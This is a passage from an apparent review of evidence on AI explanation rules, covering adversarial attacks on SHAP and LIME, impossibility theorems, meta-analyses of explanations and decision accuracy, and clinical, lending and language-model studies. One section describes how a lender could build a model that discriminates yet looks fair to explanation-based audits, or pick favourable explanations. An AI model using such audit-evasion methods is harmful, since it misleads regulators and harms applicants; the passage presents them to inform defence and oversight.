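The team's view of evidence changed most. At first it relied on what developers could easily document, such as accuracy figures, data sources and SHAP charts. In the sixth week, an adviser suggested asking developers how they would make sure that users did not misunderstand the output. The team realised that none of its existing evidence addressed this question, and concluded that developers would often need to run studies with real people. Even so, the seventh-week draft did not require proof that explanations worked.

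Nahar and colleagues are optimistic about the result because two students with little experience produced rules that both sides found reasonable. They recommend this kind of extended collaboration over the short workshops and written comments through which businesses and consumer groups took part in Colorado. But they tested the method with only this pair and no real product, and they did not arrive at a policy they would recommend widely.

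The developer experiment is a further reason for caution, because developers who received its long policy without the weekly discussions still wrote explanations that few patients could follow. This happened even though the policy closely resembles the seventh-week draft, with the same reading level and many of the same items, and asked for evidence that the documentation was effective. The computing student may have improved more because colleagues kept telling her what patients and borrowers needed to know than because of the final wording. If so, a regulator that publishes a carefully negotiated rule will pass on only part of what its drafters learned.

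### Clear explanations that misrepresent the model

A well-written explanation can still be unfaithful, because the software that generates it may misrepresent the model. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, usually feed the model many altered versions of a person's data and measure how the output changes. Some of these versions describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

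A dishonest lender could exploit this with a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves fairly when the data look artificial. The explanation would then describe the fair behaviour, which real applicants never encounter. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes research from 2020 in which this approach consistently made SHAP and LIME give misleading explanations of models that predicted income and reoffending. It also describes a 2022 proof that a company can make an unfair model appear fair even when its predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations generated afterwards and does not inspect the model itself.

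A later paper, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), found that the importance SHAP assigns to a characteristic such as race depends on how the developer encodes it in the data. A company could therefore make race look less important through what appears to be a routine technical choice.

Researchers have also developed better defences. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) found that some combinations of SHAP and LIME detected hidden bias substantially better than either method alone. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tested models that concealed their use of a sensitive characteristic behind a harmless decoy. In nine of ten experiments, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive characteristic as most important at most 5% of the time, and in the tenth they still picked the decoy more often. The paper's own method identified the sensitive characteristic correctly.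 However, the attack was originally designed to fool LIME and SHAP, so the result is weaker evidence of how the new method would perform against a lender who sets out to deceive it.

A lender may not need to tamper with anything to give an explanation that suits it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports that four attribution methods gave markedly different explanations of the same decision about the same person. It also reports more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant under a typical complex model of German credit data. The lender can send whichever one it prefers without saying anything false.

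Bordt and colleagues conclude that these explanations are unsuitable when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests. Their argument fits a refused loan better than the retinopathy app, whose developer and users both want the right diagnosis. They may also underestimate what a regulator can do about loans. A rule could fix the method and the comparison group in advance, leaving the bank less room to choose. The chosen explanation would still not be the only correct one, and an auditor would need access to the model to check that the bank had followed the rule. Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor with such access would usually do better to test the model's decisions directly.

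A mathematical result supports this view. SHAP's contributions, as in the loan example, add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods whose contributions add up in this way and which also explain the sum of two models by adding their explanations. It proves that for reasonably flexible models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, including what an applicant would have to change. Once someone has specified the question, running the model repeatedly can work better. For example, to find out whether the collection account led to the refusal, the bank could delete it from the applicant's file and score her again.

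### When a rule asks for too much

Even an honest developer with a perfect method cannot always make an explanation both simple and accurate. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) expresses this as a condition that a rule must satisfy. It treats an explanation of an AI model, f, as a second model, g, meant to reproduce f's outputs. The explanation's complexity, K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the same outputs as g.

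A regulator could limit an explanation's complexity to at most k and its error in reproducing f to at most δ (delta). Rao defines κ_f(δ) (kappa) as the lowest complexity at which an explanation of f can keep its error within δ. If k is less than κ_f(δ), no explanation of f can meet both limits.

Suppose, for example, that a bank divides its applicants into eight equal groups by savings, from lowest to highest, and its model refuses groups 1, 2 and 5 and accepts the rest. Refusing group 5 while accepting group 4 is odd, but complex models can behave this way. Program length is awkward to work with, so this example measures an explanation's complexity by its number of cut-offs, the points on the savings scale where the answer changes.

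| Cut-offs allowed | Best available explanation | Share of applicants it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The bank accepts everyone | 3 in 8 (37.5%) |
| 1 | The bank refuses groups 1 and 2 and accepts the rest | 1 in 8 (12.5%) |
| 2 | No better than with one cut-off | 1 in 8 (12.5%) |
| 3 | The bank refuses groups 1, 2 and 5 and accepts the rest | 0 |

If the regulator allows an error of at most 5%, the explanation needs three cut-offs, so κ_f(0.05) = 3. A rule that also allowed no more than two cut-offs would be impossible to meet. The regulator could either allow a third cut-off or accept an error of 12.5%, which requires only one cut-off. An error of 12.5% looks reasonable on average, but everyone in group 5 would receive an explanation that wrongly implied the bank should have accepted them.

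The condition follows almost immediately from the definitions. Determining how large κ_f(δ) is for real models is harder. Rao gives an upper bound for models whose outputs change smoothly, by dividing each input into intervals and recording one answer for every combination. With ten intervals, two inputs produce 100 combinations and ten inputs produce 10 billion. Many models need far fewer. For example, a simple points system with ten inputs is easy to describe because each input adds or subtracts points in the same way for everyone.

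Rao also shows that an explanation covering only cases close to one person's can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model. In the example, the bank could tell an applicant in group 2 that it would have accepted her in group 3, which is short and true. Duties to explain an individual decision, such as those in US credit law and Article 86 of the AI Act, are therefore much easier to satisfy than a duty to describe everything a model does. The applicant could still wrongly assume that saving even more would be equally safe, when it would eventually take her into group 5.

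None of the laws described earlier sets a value for k or δ. They use words like "meaningful" and "clear", so nobody can prove that compliance is impossible. Rao goes too far in suggesting that Article 13 of the AI Act may be contradictory for complex models. Article 13 requires output that deployers can interpret, not a simplified copy that predicts what the model will do. A list of the main reasons for a refusal isn't such a copy either. Program length is also a poor measure of how hard something is to read, since a patient may not understand even a very short formula.

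Rao's related claim that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI, understandable explanations and negligible error also needs qualification. The theorem behind it proves that an explanation much simpler than the model must give a different result from the model for at least one possible input. That input might describe a person who will never apply for a loan, in which case the difference would matter very little.

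The result is more useful as a warning about rules that limit only the length of an explanation or only its error. The three-line limit in the drafting exercise restricted length but not error. A developer can always comply with such a rule by leaving things out, so the rule would never look impossible to meet, and people reading the explanation could not tell what was missing. A regulator that wants explanations to be both short and accurate may have to restrict the models themselves, as the US consumer bureau did in its 2022 circular.

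## What pooled experiments show about explanations and decision quality

Even a clear and faithful explanation improves decisions only if it helps people make better use of an AI system's output. Researchers have tested whether explanations do this in dozens of experiments, in which people decide with an AI system's help whether a borrower will repay, a mushroom is edible or a hotel review is fake. In some experiments explanations improved decisions, while in others they made no difference or made decisions worse. A meta-analysis combines such results into one average, called the pooled effect.

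Participants in these experiments act as decision-makers, so the results are relevant to rules that rely on a professional using an explanation to judge an output, such as Article 14 of the AI Act and the US exemption for medical software. The results are much weaker evidence of how explanations affect a refused applicant who is deciding whether to complain.

### How researchers combine experiments

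Experiments score performance on different scales, so researchers convert each result into a standardised mean difference (SMD) before pooling them. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Suppose loan officers who see only an AI system's advice get 70% of cases right on average, those who also see explanations get 71%, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. The SMD is then 0.1. By convention, an SMD of about 0.2 is small and about 0.5 is medium.

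The simplest way to average the results assumes that every experiment measures the same true effect and that only chance makes them differ. That is implausible when one experiment is about mushrooms and another about loans. A random-effects model lets the true effect vary from one experiment to the next. It describes the result of experiment i as

y_i = μ + u_i + e_i

Here μ (mu) is the average true effect, u_i is how far the true effect in experiment i lies from that average, and e_i is the sampling error from testing a limited number of people. The standard deviation of the u_i is τ (tau), which measures heterogeneity, the real variation between experiments. Each experiment gets a weight of 1/(v_i + τ²), where v_i is the variance of e_i.

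Suppose an experiment with 400 participants has an SMD of 0.3 and another with 100 participants has an SMD of −0.1. Their sampling variances are about 0.01 and 0.04. If τ is zero, the larger experiment gets 80% of the weight and the pooled effect is 0.22. If τ is 0.2, the larger experiment gets 62% of the weight and the pooled effect is 0.15. The larger experiment's estimate is more precise for its own setting, but it still covers only one setting.

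The model produces a confidence interval and a prediction interval, which are easy to confuse. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, μ, and narrows as experiments accumulate. The prediction interval is the range in which the true effect in a new, comparable setting should lie, and adding experiments cannot make it narrower than the real variation between settings. A regulator writing a rule for one sector needs the prediction interval, because the rule will apply in that sector, not in an average of the settings studied.

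### Separating the explanation from the advice

The result also depends on the comparison group. Suppose loan officers working alone get 60% of cases right, officers with AI advice get 70%, and officers with advice and an explanation get 71%. Comparing the last group with the first shows a gain of 11 points, but the advice accounts for 10 of them. An explanation mandate adds an explanation to advice the officers would have received anyway, so the relevant figure is the 1-point difference between the last two groups.

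Reviews that count successful studies can blur the distinction between the effect of explanations and the effect of AI predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports positive effects on diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies, but many of these studies compared clinicians' accuracy before and after they received AI help. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with a system that gave both predictions and explanations, and the predictions alone might have produced the same gain. Another medical review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, includes 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI.

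Trust is not a good measure of decision quality either. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) pools 90 studies of explainability and trust, but people can trust a system more while making worse decisions with it. The second medical review describes studies in which clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing an explanation of incorrect advice. This loss of trust was desirable because it made them less likely to accept the advice.

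### A small average gain

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the largest meta-analysis to isolate the effect of explanations, covering 33 studies from 27 articles. People who received AI advice with explanations performed better than people with no support by an SMD of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). They performed better than people who received the advice alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), in a comparison of 7,706 participants. If the standard deviation is 10 points, as in the loan example, these effects are gains of about 5 points and 1 point. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the advice, although subtracting one estimate from the other would not give its exact effect because they draw on partly different experiments.

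Even a gain of 1 percentage point would mean about 1,000 more correct decisions a year for a lender that decides 100,000 applications. A regulator has to judge how confident it can be that its own sector would see that gain.

Haag included only experiments in which each decision was either right or wrong and separate groups received different kinds of support. The analysis leaves out studies that asked participants to predict the model's output, so it measures more than comprehension. It also excludes explanations shown only after a task, which might have helped participants learn for the next one. It measures only accuracy, not whether explanations made decisions faster or less tiring. Some of the groups without explanations saw a confidence score next to the advice, which may have made explanations seem to add less.

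As studies have accumulated, the estimated average gain from explained over unexplained advice has become more precise but barely changed. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence...*, drew on nine articles and estimated the gain at 0.07, with an interval of −0.15 to 0.30. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, used 14 articles and estimated it at 0.09, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.18. The three analyses share some experiments, so they don't confirm one another independently.

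With 27 articles, the interval just excludes zero, and leaving out any single comparison moves the estimate no further than 0.08 or 0.10. But the interval's lower limit is only 0.01, and it may be too high. Haag's estimate combines 68 comparisons from at most 33 studies, because researchers often test several explanations against one control group. Haag divides that control group among the comparisons to avoid counting the same people repeatedly, but comparisons that share a task and a pool of participants may still resemble each other. If they do, the analysis contains less independent information than 68 separate comparisons would, and the correct interval could include zero.

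### Study quality and types of explanation

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted its result. Common problems included failing to describe how participants were assigned to groups and excluding people after the experiment began. The 17 studies with a low risk of bias showed a gain of 0.05 over unexplained advice, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.14. The gain was 0.11 in the 12 studies with some concerns and 0.28 in the four with a high risk. Differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls to 0.07 and its interval, −0.01 to 0.15, includes zero.

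The evidence that effects grow steadily with risk of bias is too weak to conclude that the real effect is 0.05 and that poor methods produced the rest. In Haag's 2024 analysis, studies with some concerns showed a slightly negative effect, lower than that in the low-risk studies. When Haag compared explained advice with no support, the low-risk studies also showed a larger gain than those with some concerns. In both analyses, the few high-risk studies report unusually large benefits from explanations. A regulator has good reason to discount those studies, and the remaining evidence is compatible with a small gain or none.

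The type of explanation did not make a significant difference. Haag's two analyses show how unstable the ranking is:

| Explanation type | Gain over unexplained advice, 14 articles (2024) | Gain over unexplained advice, 27 articles (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Counterfactual | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.39) | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |
| Example-based | 0.18 (−0.43 to 0.80) | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |

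Feature attribution had the lowest estimate in 2024 and the highest in 2026, when it was also the only explanation type whose interval excluded zero. But the types' intervals overlap heavily, and a test found no statistically significant difference between them (p = 0.49), so these results do not show that feature attribution works better than the others. A law that required one type based on the 2024 ranking would have looked mistaken two years later.

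Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than the explanation's type. A counterfactual explanation might help someone explore how a system behaves but distract someone who has to classify cases quickly. This is plausible and would explain why each type does well in some experiments and badly in others. But Haag did not measure fit, so the pooled results can't confirm it.

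### What to expect in a new setting

In Haag's comparison with unexplained advice, I² is 50%, meaning that sampling error does not account for half of the variation between results. I² doesn't measure how widely the true effects vary in absolute terms, so a regulator needs a prediction interval to judge how bad or good the effect might be in a new setting.

The calculation that follows is not Haag's own but a rough reconstruction from the published figures. Haag reports a pooled effect of 0.09 and a t-statistic of 2.39, which imply a standard error of 0.09 / 2.39, or about 0.038. If the comparisons were all about the same size, the squared standard error would be roughly (τ² + v) / 68, where v is a typical sampling variance. This gives

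τ² + v ≈ 68 × 0.038² ≈ 0.10

An I² of 50% means that about half of this total is real variation, so τ² is about 0.05 and τ about 0.22. An estimate based on the number of participants also puts τ near 0.2. With about 113 people per comparison, v would be about 4/113, or 0.035, and an equal τ² would make τ about 0.19.

The prediction interval extends about two standard deviations either side of the average, from roughly −0.35 to 0.5. For the loan officers, that ranges from 3.5 points worse to 5 points better. If true effects follow a bell curve, explanations would reduce accuracy in about a third of new settings. The prediction interval published by Schemmer and colleagues, −0.59 to 0.74, also includes sizeable harm and benefit.

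Haag found that five of the 68 comparisons lay unusually far from the average and account for much of this variation. Without them, the pooled effect is 0.10, its confidence interval is 0.04 to 0.16, and I² falls to 15%. The same rough calculation then gives a τ of about 0.09 and a prediction interval of about −0.1 to 0.3. Explanations would reduce accuracy in about 15% of new settings, usually only slightly.

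The narrower interval is a best case because it leaves out all five outlying comparisons. Even if the statistical model were exactly right, about three of 68 comparisons would lie that far out by chance, so removing all five makes the rest look more alike than they are. Removing them also slightly raised the average, so at least one must have been well below it. Haag thinks the five probably reflect differences in context, and a regulator cannot know in advance whether its sector will resemble them or the other 63.

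Both intervals also assume that the new setting is comparable to those in the experiments. Most of the experiments used short classification tasks, which are unlike many regulated decisions. The uncertainty for a benefits office, for example, is probably greater than either interval indicates.

### Explanations with and without feedback

Other meta-analyses examine more broadly whether people and AI systems work well together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, by a Hedges' g of 0.64 (a version of the SMD that corrects for small samples), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. In one experiment they describe, people alone classified 55% of hotel reviews correctly, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help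 69%.

Explanations made little difference on either measure. Relative to the better of human or AI alone, the average effect was −0.25 in experiments with explanations and −0.21 in those without. Relative to unaided humans, the averages were 0.62 and 0.65. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how tasks are divided between humans and AI. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, AI systems and participants, and any of these differences could have hidden an effect. Results also varied widely between experiments (I² was 97.7% for the first measure), so explanations may have mattered in some settings.

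Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, looked for such settings by re-analysing the same experiments. Participants rarely had a chance to learn. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any condition.

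Feedback could plausibly change how useful an explanation is. People who learn the right answer after seeing the AI's advice and explanation can gradually work out which explanations tend to come with bad advice. Without that feedback, a convincing explanation of wrong advice looks much like a convincing explanation of correct advice.

The results fit this account. When participants had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11). When participants had both, the combination did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. In experiments without explanations, there was no good evidence that feedback mattered.

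This finding is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. The positive estimate rests on 24 results from only four studies, and no study in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, although the direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues accounted for a range of study characteristics one at a time. They also count 172 results with explanations, while the original analysis of the same data counted 142, so it is not always clear which experiments included an explanation.

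An estimate of 0.30 means that people with explanations and feedback outperformed both humans alone and the AI alone. The explanations may not have caused this gain, because people given unexplained advice and the same feedback might have done as well. In one of the four studies, on predicting reoffending, explanations did not significantly improve on the AI's predictions alone.

If feedback proves necessary, many explanation duties will be hard to make effective. A radiologist may learn from a later biopsy whether the AI was right, but a loan officer waits months or years to see whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have. Berger and colleagues caution that late or unreliable feedback obstructs learning. Employers could train loan officers on past cases with known outcomes. Refused applicants have no equivalent training, and they usually receive one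 explanation of one decision, so they have no series of cases to learn from.

### Why a newer analysis looks more favourable

The most recent evidence seems at first to contradict the finding that explanations add little. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) describe a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI, such as chatbots. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of human or AI alone, by 0.35. This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over unaided humans (p = 0.002).

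The four analyses ask different questions, which accounts for much of the apparent disagreement.

| Analysis | AI systems | Comparison | Result for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag, 2026 | Mostly predictive models | The same task and advice, with and without an explanation | Gain of 0.09 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Mostly not generative | Experiments with explanations against experiments without | No significant difference |
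| Berger and colleagues | The same as in the 2024 analysis | Experiments with explanations, divided by whether they gave feedback | −0.31 without feedback, 0.30 with it |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Generative only | Experiments with explanations against experiments without, by their gain over unaided humans | Larger gains (p = 0.002) |

Only Haag compares groups that did the same task with and without an explanation. The others compare different experiments, so other differences between those experiments can affect the result. Suppose explanations have no effect at all, and researchers run 20 experiments. Ten use a strong AI system that improves on unaided humans by 0.8, and eight of those include explanations. The other ten use a weak system that improves on unaided humans by 0.3, and only two of those include explanations. The average gain is then (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.70 in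 experiments with explanations and (2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.40 in those without. Explanations appear to add 0.30, but only because most of the experiments that included them used the strong system.

Something similar could explain the 2026 result, since Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains over unaided humans where the AI outperformed those humans. They call their comparisons exploratory and did not correct for testing many characteristics at once, so a few low p-values are likely by chance alone. A p-value of 0.002 is low enough that chance is not the obvious explanation, but other differences between the experiments could still explain the result.

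The finding might also be real and specific to generative AI. A chatbot's explanation can contain facts or reasoning that help with the task, whether or not they reflect how the model reached its answer. A SHAP chart for a credit score offers much less of this help. If this is why the gains are larger, they come from better advice, and a mandate for faithful explanations would not necessarily produce the same gains.

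The 2026 analysis excludes simple predictive models and rule-based decision aids, so it is of little use to a regulator of conventional credit scoring. It is more relevant to an employer whose managers ask a chatbot to assess job applications. Even for that employer, the most useful experiment would be one in which all the managers receive the same recommendations, half of them also see explanations, and half of each group are told afterwards which recommendations were right.

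## What studies in particular settings show

A regulator writing rules for hospitals or lenders can use studies of people doing roughly the job in question, as well as the pooled average. Clinicians have taken part in dozens of these studies. Loan officers and recruiters seldom take part, and members of the public usually play their roles in online experiments. There is even less evidence about the people affected by the decisions, although legislators wrote many explanation duties for their benefit.

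### Clinicians and biased advice

The US exemption for medical software relies on clinicians to notice when a recommendation has a poor basis. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested something close to this in a trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023. The Hospitalist reports that they surveyed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states between April 2022 and January 2023. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

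The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to McKnight's Senior Living, they judged two cases without AI help to set a baseline. They judged another three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.

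In a study of AI-assisted diagnosis of hospitalized patients, the explanations were images that highlighted what the model had relied on, so a clinician could see the biased model's fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. With standard predictions and explanations, clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than at baseline. Biased predictions made them 11.3 points less accurate, and explanations did not reduce this harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023).

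By a rough calculation, the benefit is cancelled when about 28% of predictions are biased. If a share q of predictions is biased, and explanations leave the harm at 11.3 points, the average change in accuracy is 4.4(1 − q) − 11.3q, which is negative once q exceeds 4.4/15.7. Below that share, a hospital's diagnoses could improve overall while getting worse for a group the model is wrong about, such as patients over 80.

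The trial supports a rule that developers test their models for bias before clinicians use them, because clinicians did not make up for the bias even when they could see its cause. It is only indirect evidence about the exemption, since software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The trial is also older and tested only one kind of explanation. A highlighted region leaves the clinician to work out why the region matters, and a written warning might have worked better.

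### Later studies of medical images

The May 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies, nearly half of them from 2025. Its accounts of four of the stronger studies are more useful to a regulator than its totals.

| Participants | Task | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | Reading 25 brain scans | No AI, then AI predictions, then predictions with highlighted images | 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5% correct |
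| 28 clinicians | Diagnosing breast cancer | Increasing levels of explanation | More detail reduced understanding and accuracy and left trust unchanged |
| 45 emergency physicians | Treating real patients | Diagnoses before and after seeing a prediction with a highlighted image | Physicians did not change their diagnoses |
| 46 clinicians in six hospitals | Reading pregnancy ultrasounds | Ratings of explanations based on medical concepts | Clinicians found one type useful in 72.4% of cases |

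The predictions accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points by which the neurosurgeons improved. The remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. All the surgeons went through the three conditions in the same order, so practice may also have contributed. The study could support a hospital's decision to buy the system, but not a regulation requiring the images.

The breast cancer study is relevant to rules that require explanations to contain a growing list of items. It could support limiting the required detail, or requiring only a short explanation with more available on request, although 28 clinicians is a small sample on which to base either rule.

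The emergency department study comes closest to showing what a mandate would do, because the physicians were treating patients at the time. They kept their original diagnoses even though the model was accurate. They received the prediction and its explanation together, so it is unclear whether they disregarded the explanation or the AI altogether. Either way, requiring an on-screen explanation achieves little if clinicians have already decided on a diagnosis.

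The ultrasound study measured whether clinicians liked the explanations. The results could help a hospital choose between products, but they are not evidence that the explanations improve diagnoses.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Explanations made clinicians safer in two, less safe in two and no different in one, with mixed results in the last. In one of the negative studies, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases it had misclassified. The systems in both positive studies were designed to prevent this. One slowed the clinician down, and the other presented contrasting explanations that argued for opposing conclusions. These two studies would support rules about how clinicians use an explanation more than a rule that they must receive one.

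A study that leaves out wrong advice can make explanations look better than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that made people accept any advice, right or wrong, would have done well in that study. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing different types of error.

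Most studies in the imaging review were also small, with 33 of the 51 involving ten or fewer clinicians. The reviewers rated 31 at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covered health care more widely. Its reviewers read 274 papers that had seemed relevant from their titles and abstracts. Of these, 84 had no evaluation with users, 39 did not evaluate the explanation itself, and 18 tested people without the necessary knowledge, such as non-medical users judging a breast cancer prediction. After further exclusions, 82 remained. A regulator who counted papers on explainable medical AI would greatly overestimate how many contain evidence about clinicians or patients.

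### Loans, job applications and car prices

How much an explanation helps can depend on who reads it and whether the AI is right. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, re-analysed two online experiments in which 146 people decided on loan applications and 96 on job applications. Everyone saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw which details of the applicant had mattered most, while others saw a more general account of the model, such as a rule it followed. Participants answered six questions about their "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking.

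When the AI was right, explanations about the particular applicant worked better. The published coefficients imply that these explanations raised the share of correct decisions from about 49% to 59% when the AI's confidence was low, and from 73% to 81% when it was high. The paper's text gives a smaller gain, about 6%. The share of correct decisions differed more between low and high confidence than it did with and without explanations, but the high-confidence applications were different ones and may have been easier to judge.

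When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, applicant-specific explanations reduced the share of people who copied its mistake from 28% to 11% among those with a low need for cognition, but the share rose from 17% to 24% among those with a high need for cognition. Perhaps people who enjoy reasoning are better at using the details they receive to justify the AI's answer.

A regulator should be careful with this last finding. It rests on 133 decisions, about 33 in each of four groups, so a few different answers could have made it statistically insignificant (p = 0.041). The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the published coefficients, which imply much more copying in the hiring task, falling from 81% to 62% in one group and rising from 67% to 80% in the other. Both sets of figures show the same direction, but the size is uncertain.

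Cau and Spano's results could support a rule favouring explanations of the individual case over general descriptions of the model, but not a requirement to provide explanations, because everyone in the analysis received some kind of explanation.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI system's recommendation. About half the participants also saw a SHAP explanation, while the rest saw no explanation. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and they never told participants how well they were doing. They counted how often people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and how often from right to wrong.

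One study concludes that explanations can encourage people to follow bad advice. Participants who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switches from right answers to wrong ones. In the statistical model, these two routes add 0.211 and 0.217 to the effect of perceived transparency on such switches. The direct effect is −0.255, presumably because people who understand the AI's reasoning sometimes see that it is wrong. The total effect is 0.173, a modest increase in mistakes.

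However, the researchers randomised only who received explanations. They did not randomise how transparent people thought the AI was, and someone who already trusts AI may describe it as transparent because of that trust. Comparing people who received explanations with those who did not avoids this problem, and it gives much weaker evidence of harm. The correlation between receiving an explanation and switching to a wrong answer was 0.105, below the roughly 0.14 needed for statistical significance in a sample of 200. Based on the published averages, people who received explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches each over 12 cars, and fewer than 0.1 more helpful ones. The net loss is just under 2 percentage points of accuracy, which may be due to chance.

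The experiment supports requiring anyone who tests an explanation to include wrong recommendations and to count both kinds of switch, since either count alone would be misleading. It does not justify restricting explanations, especially as the AI system in it did no better than chance and an organisation would have no good reason to use such a system.

Professionals often face higher stakes than people pricing cars for a small payment, but *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that higher stakes lead people to use AI advice better. In the experiment, 52 people diagnosed a fictional disease in computer-generated creatures with an AI system's help. Some read that the disease was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus. Others read that it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50. The second group took longer but was no more accurate, and it followed wrong advice more often.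 The experiment did not test explanations, and a bonus of a few pounds is very different from responsibility for a patient. Still, a regulator should not assume that people who take a decision seriously will use AI advice well.

### Explanations written by language models

Software developers often struggle to write for lay readers, so a deployer might ask a language model to explain a technical chart in ordinary prose. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested how people respond to such prose. They showed 128 people seven charts explaining AI predictions on topics such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Each person saw every chart twice, once on its own and once with text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

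On a five-point scale, the text raised people's rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The gain was largest for people who had seen few such charts before. Only 75 participants passed all the attention checks, but the results were similar among them.

Participants did not have to show that they understood a chart or decide whether a prediction was right. That matters because people can misjudge their own understanding. In one study from the medical imaging review, what 27 ophthalmologists thought they understood about AI outputs often differed from what they actually understood.

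Truss and colleagues had told the language model to explain the chart and also to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text for the circuit boards included the statement that images like the one shown had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. That sentence could increase a reader's trust even if the reader did not understand the chart.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) measured performance, but with language models in place of human readers. Two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, then used the explanations in five tasks, making 2,730 judgements in all. The explanations did not improve accuracy in any task. When some forecasts were based on abnormal data, the explanations made the models worse at flagging the unreliable ones.

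In one task, the model chose one of four ranges for how far a forecast was from the true figure. It was right 41.7% of the time when it had the SHAP values and the forecasting system's accuracy statistics, and 39.2% of the time when it also had the prose. The difference was not significant, and its interval was wide enough to include a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Lukassen and colleagues also report that explanations inflate confidence, but in this task most of the increase came from the SHAP values and accuracy statistics. Average confidence was 3.33 out of 5 with the forecast and basic data, 3.81 once those numbers were added, and 3.92 with the prose as well.

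A language model can read SHAP values directly, so it has little to gain from a prose version, while a loan applicant who cannot read them might gain much more. The results from language models are therefore a poor guide to how much the prose would help people, but they are a good reason to check whether the prose hides signs of a bad prediction.

Neither experiment justifies treating fluent text as proof that an explanation is "meaningful". The obvious next step is to test whether people given explanations like those in the experiment by Truss and colleagues can pick out the predictions they should not trust. Until someone does this, a rule could allow deployers to use language models to write explanations, but it should not assume that these explanations will help readers make better decisions.

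### Affected people

All the participants in the studies so far acted as decision-makers or rated what they saw. A person affected by a decision might instead use an explanation to spot an error, contest the decision, or change their circumstances and try again. There is some evidence on spotting errors and very little on the other two uses.

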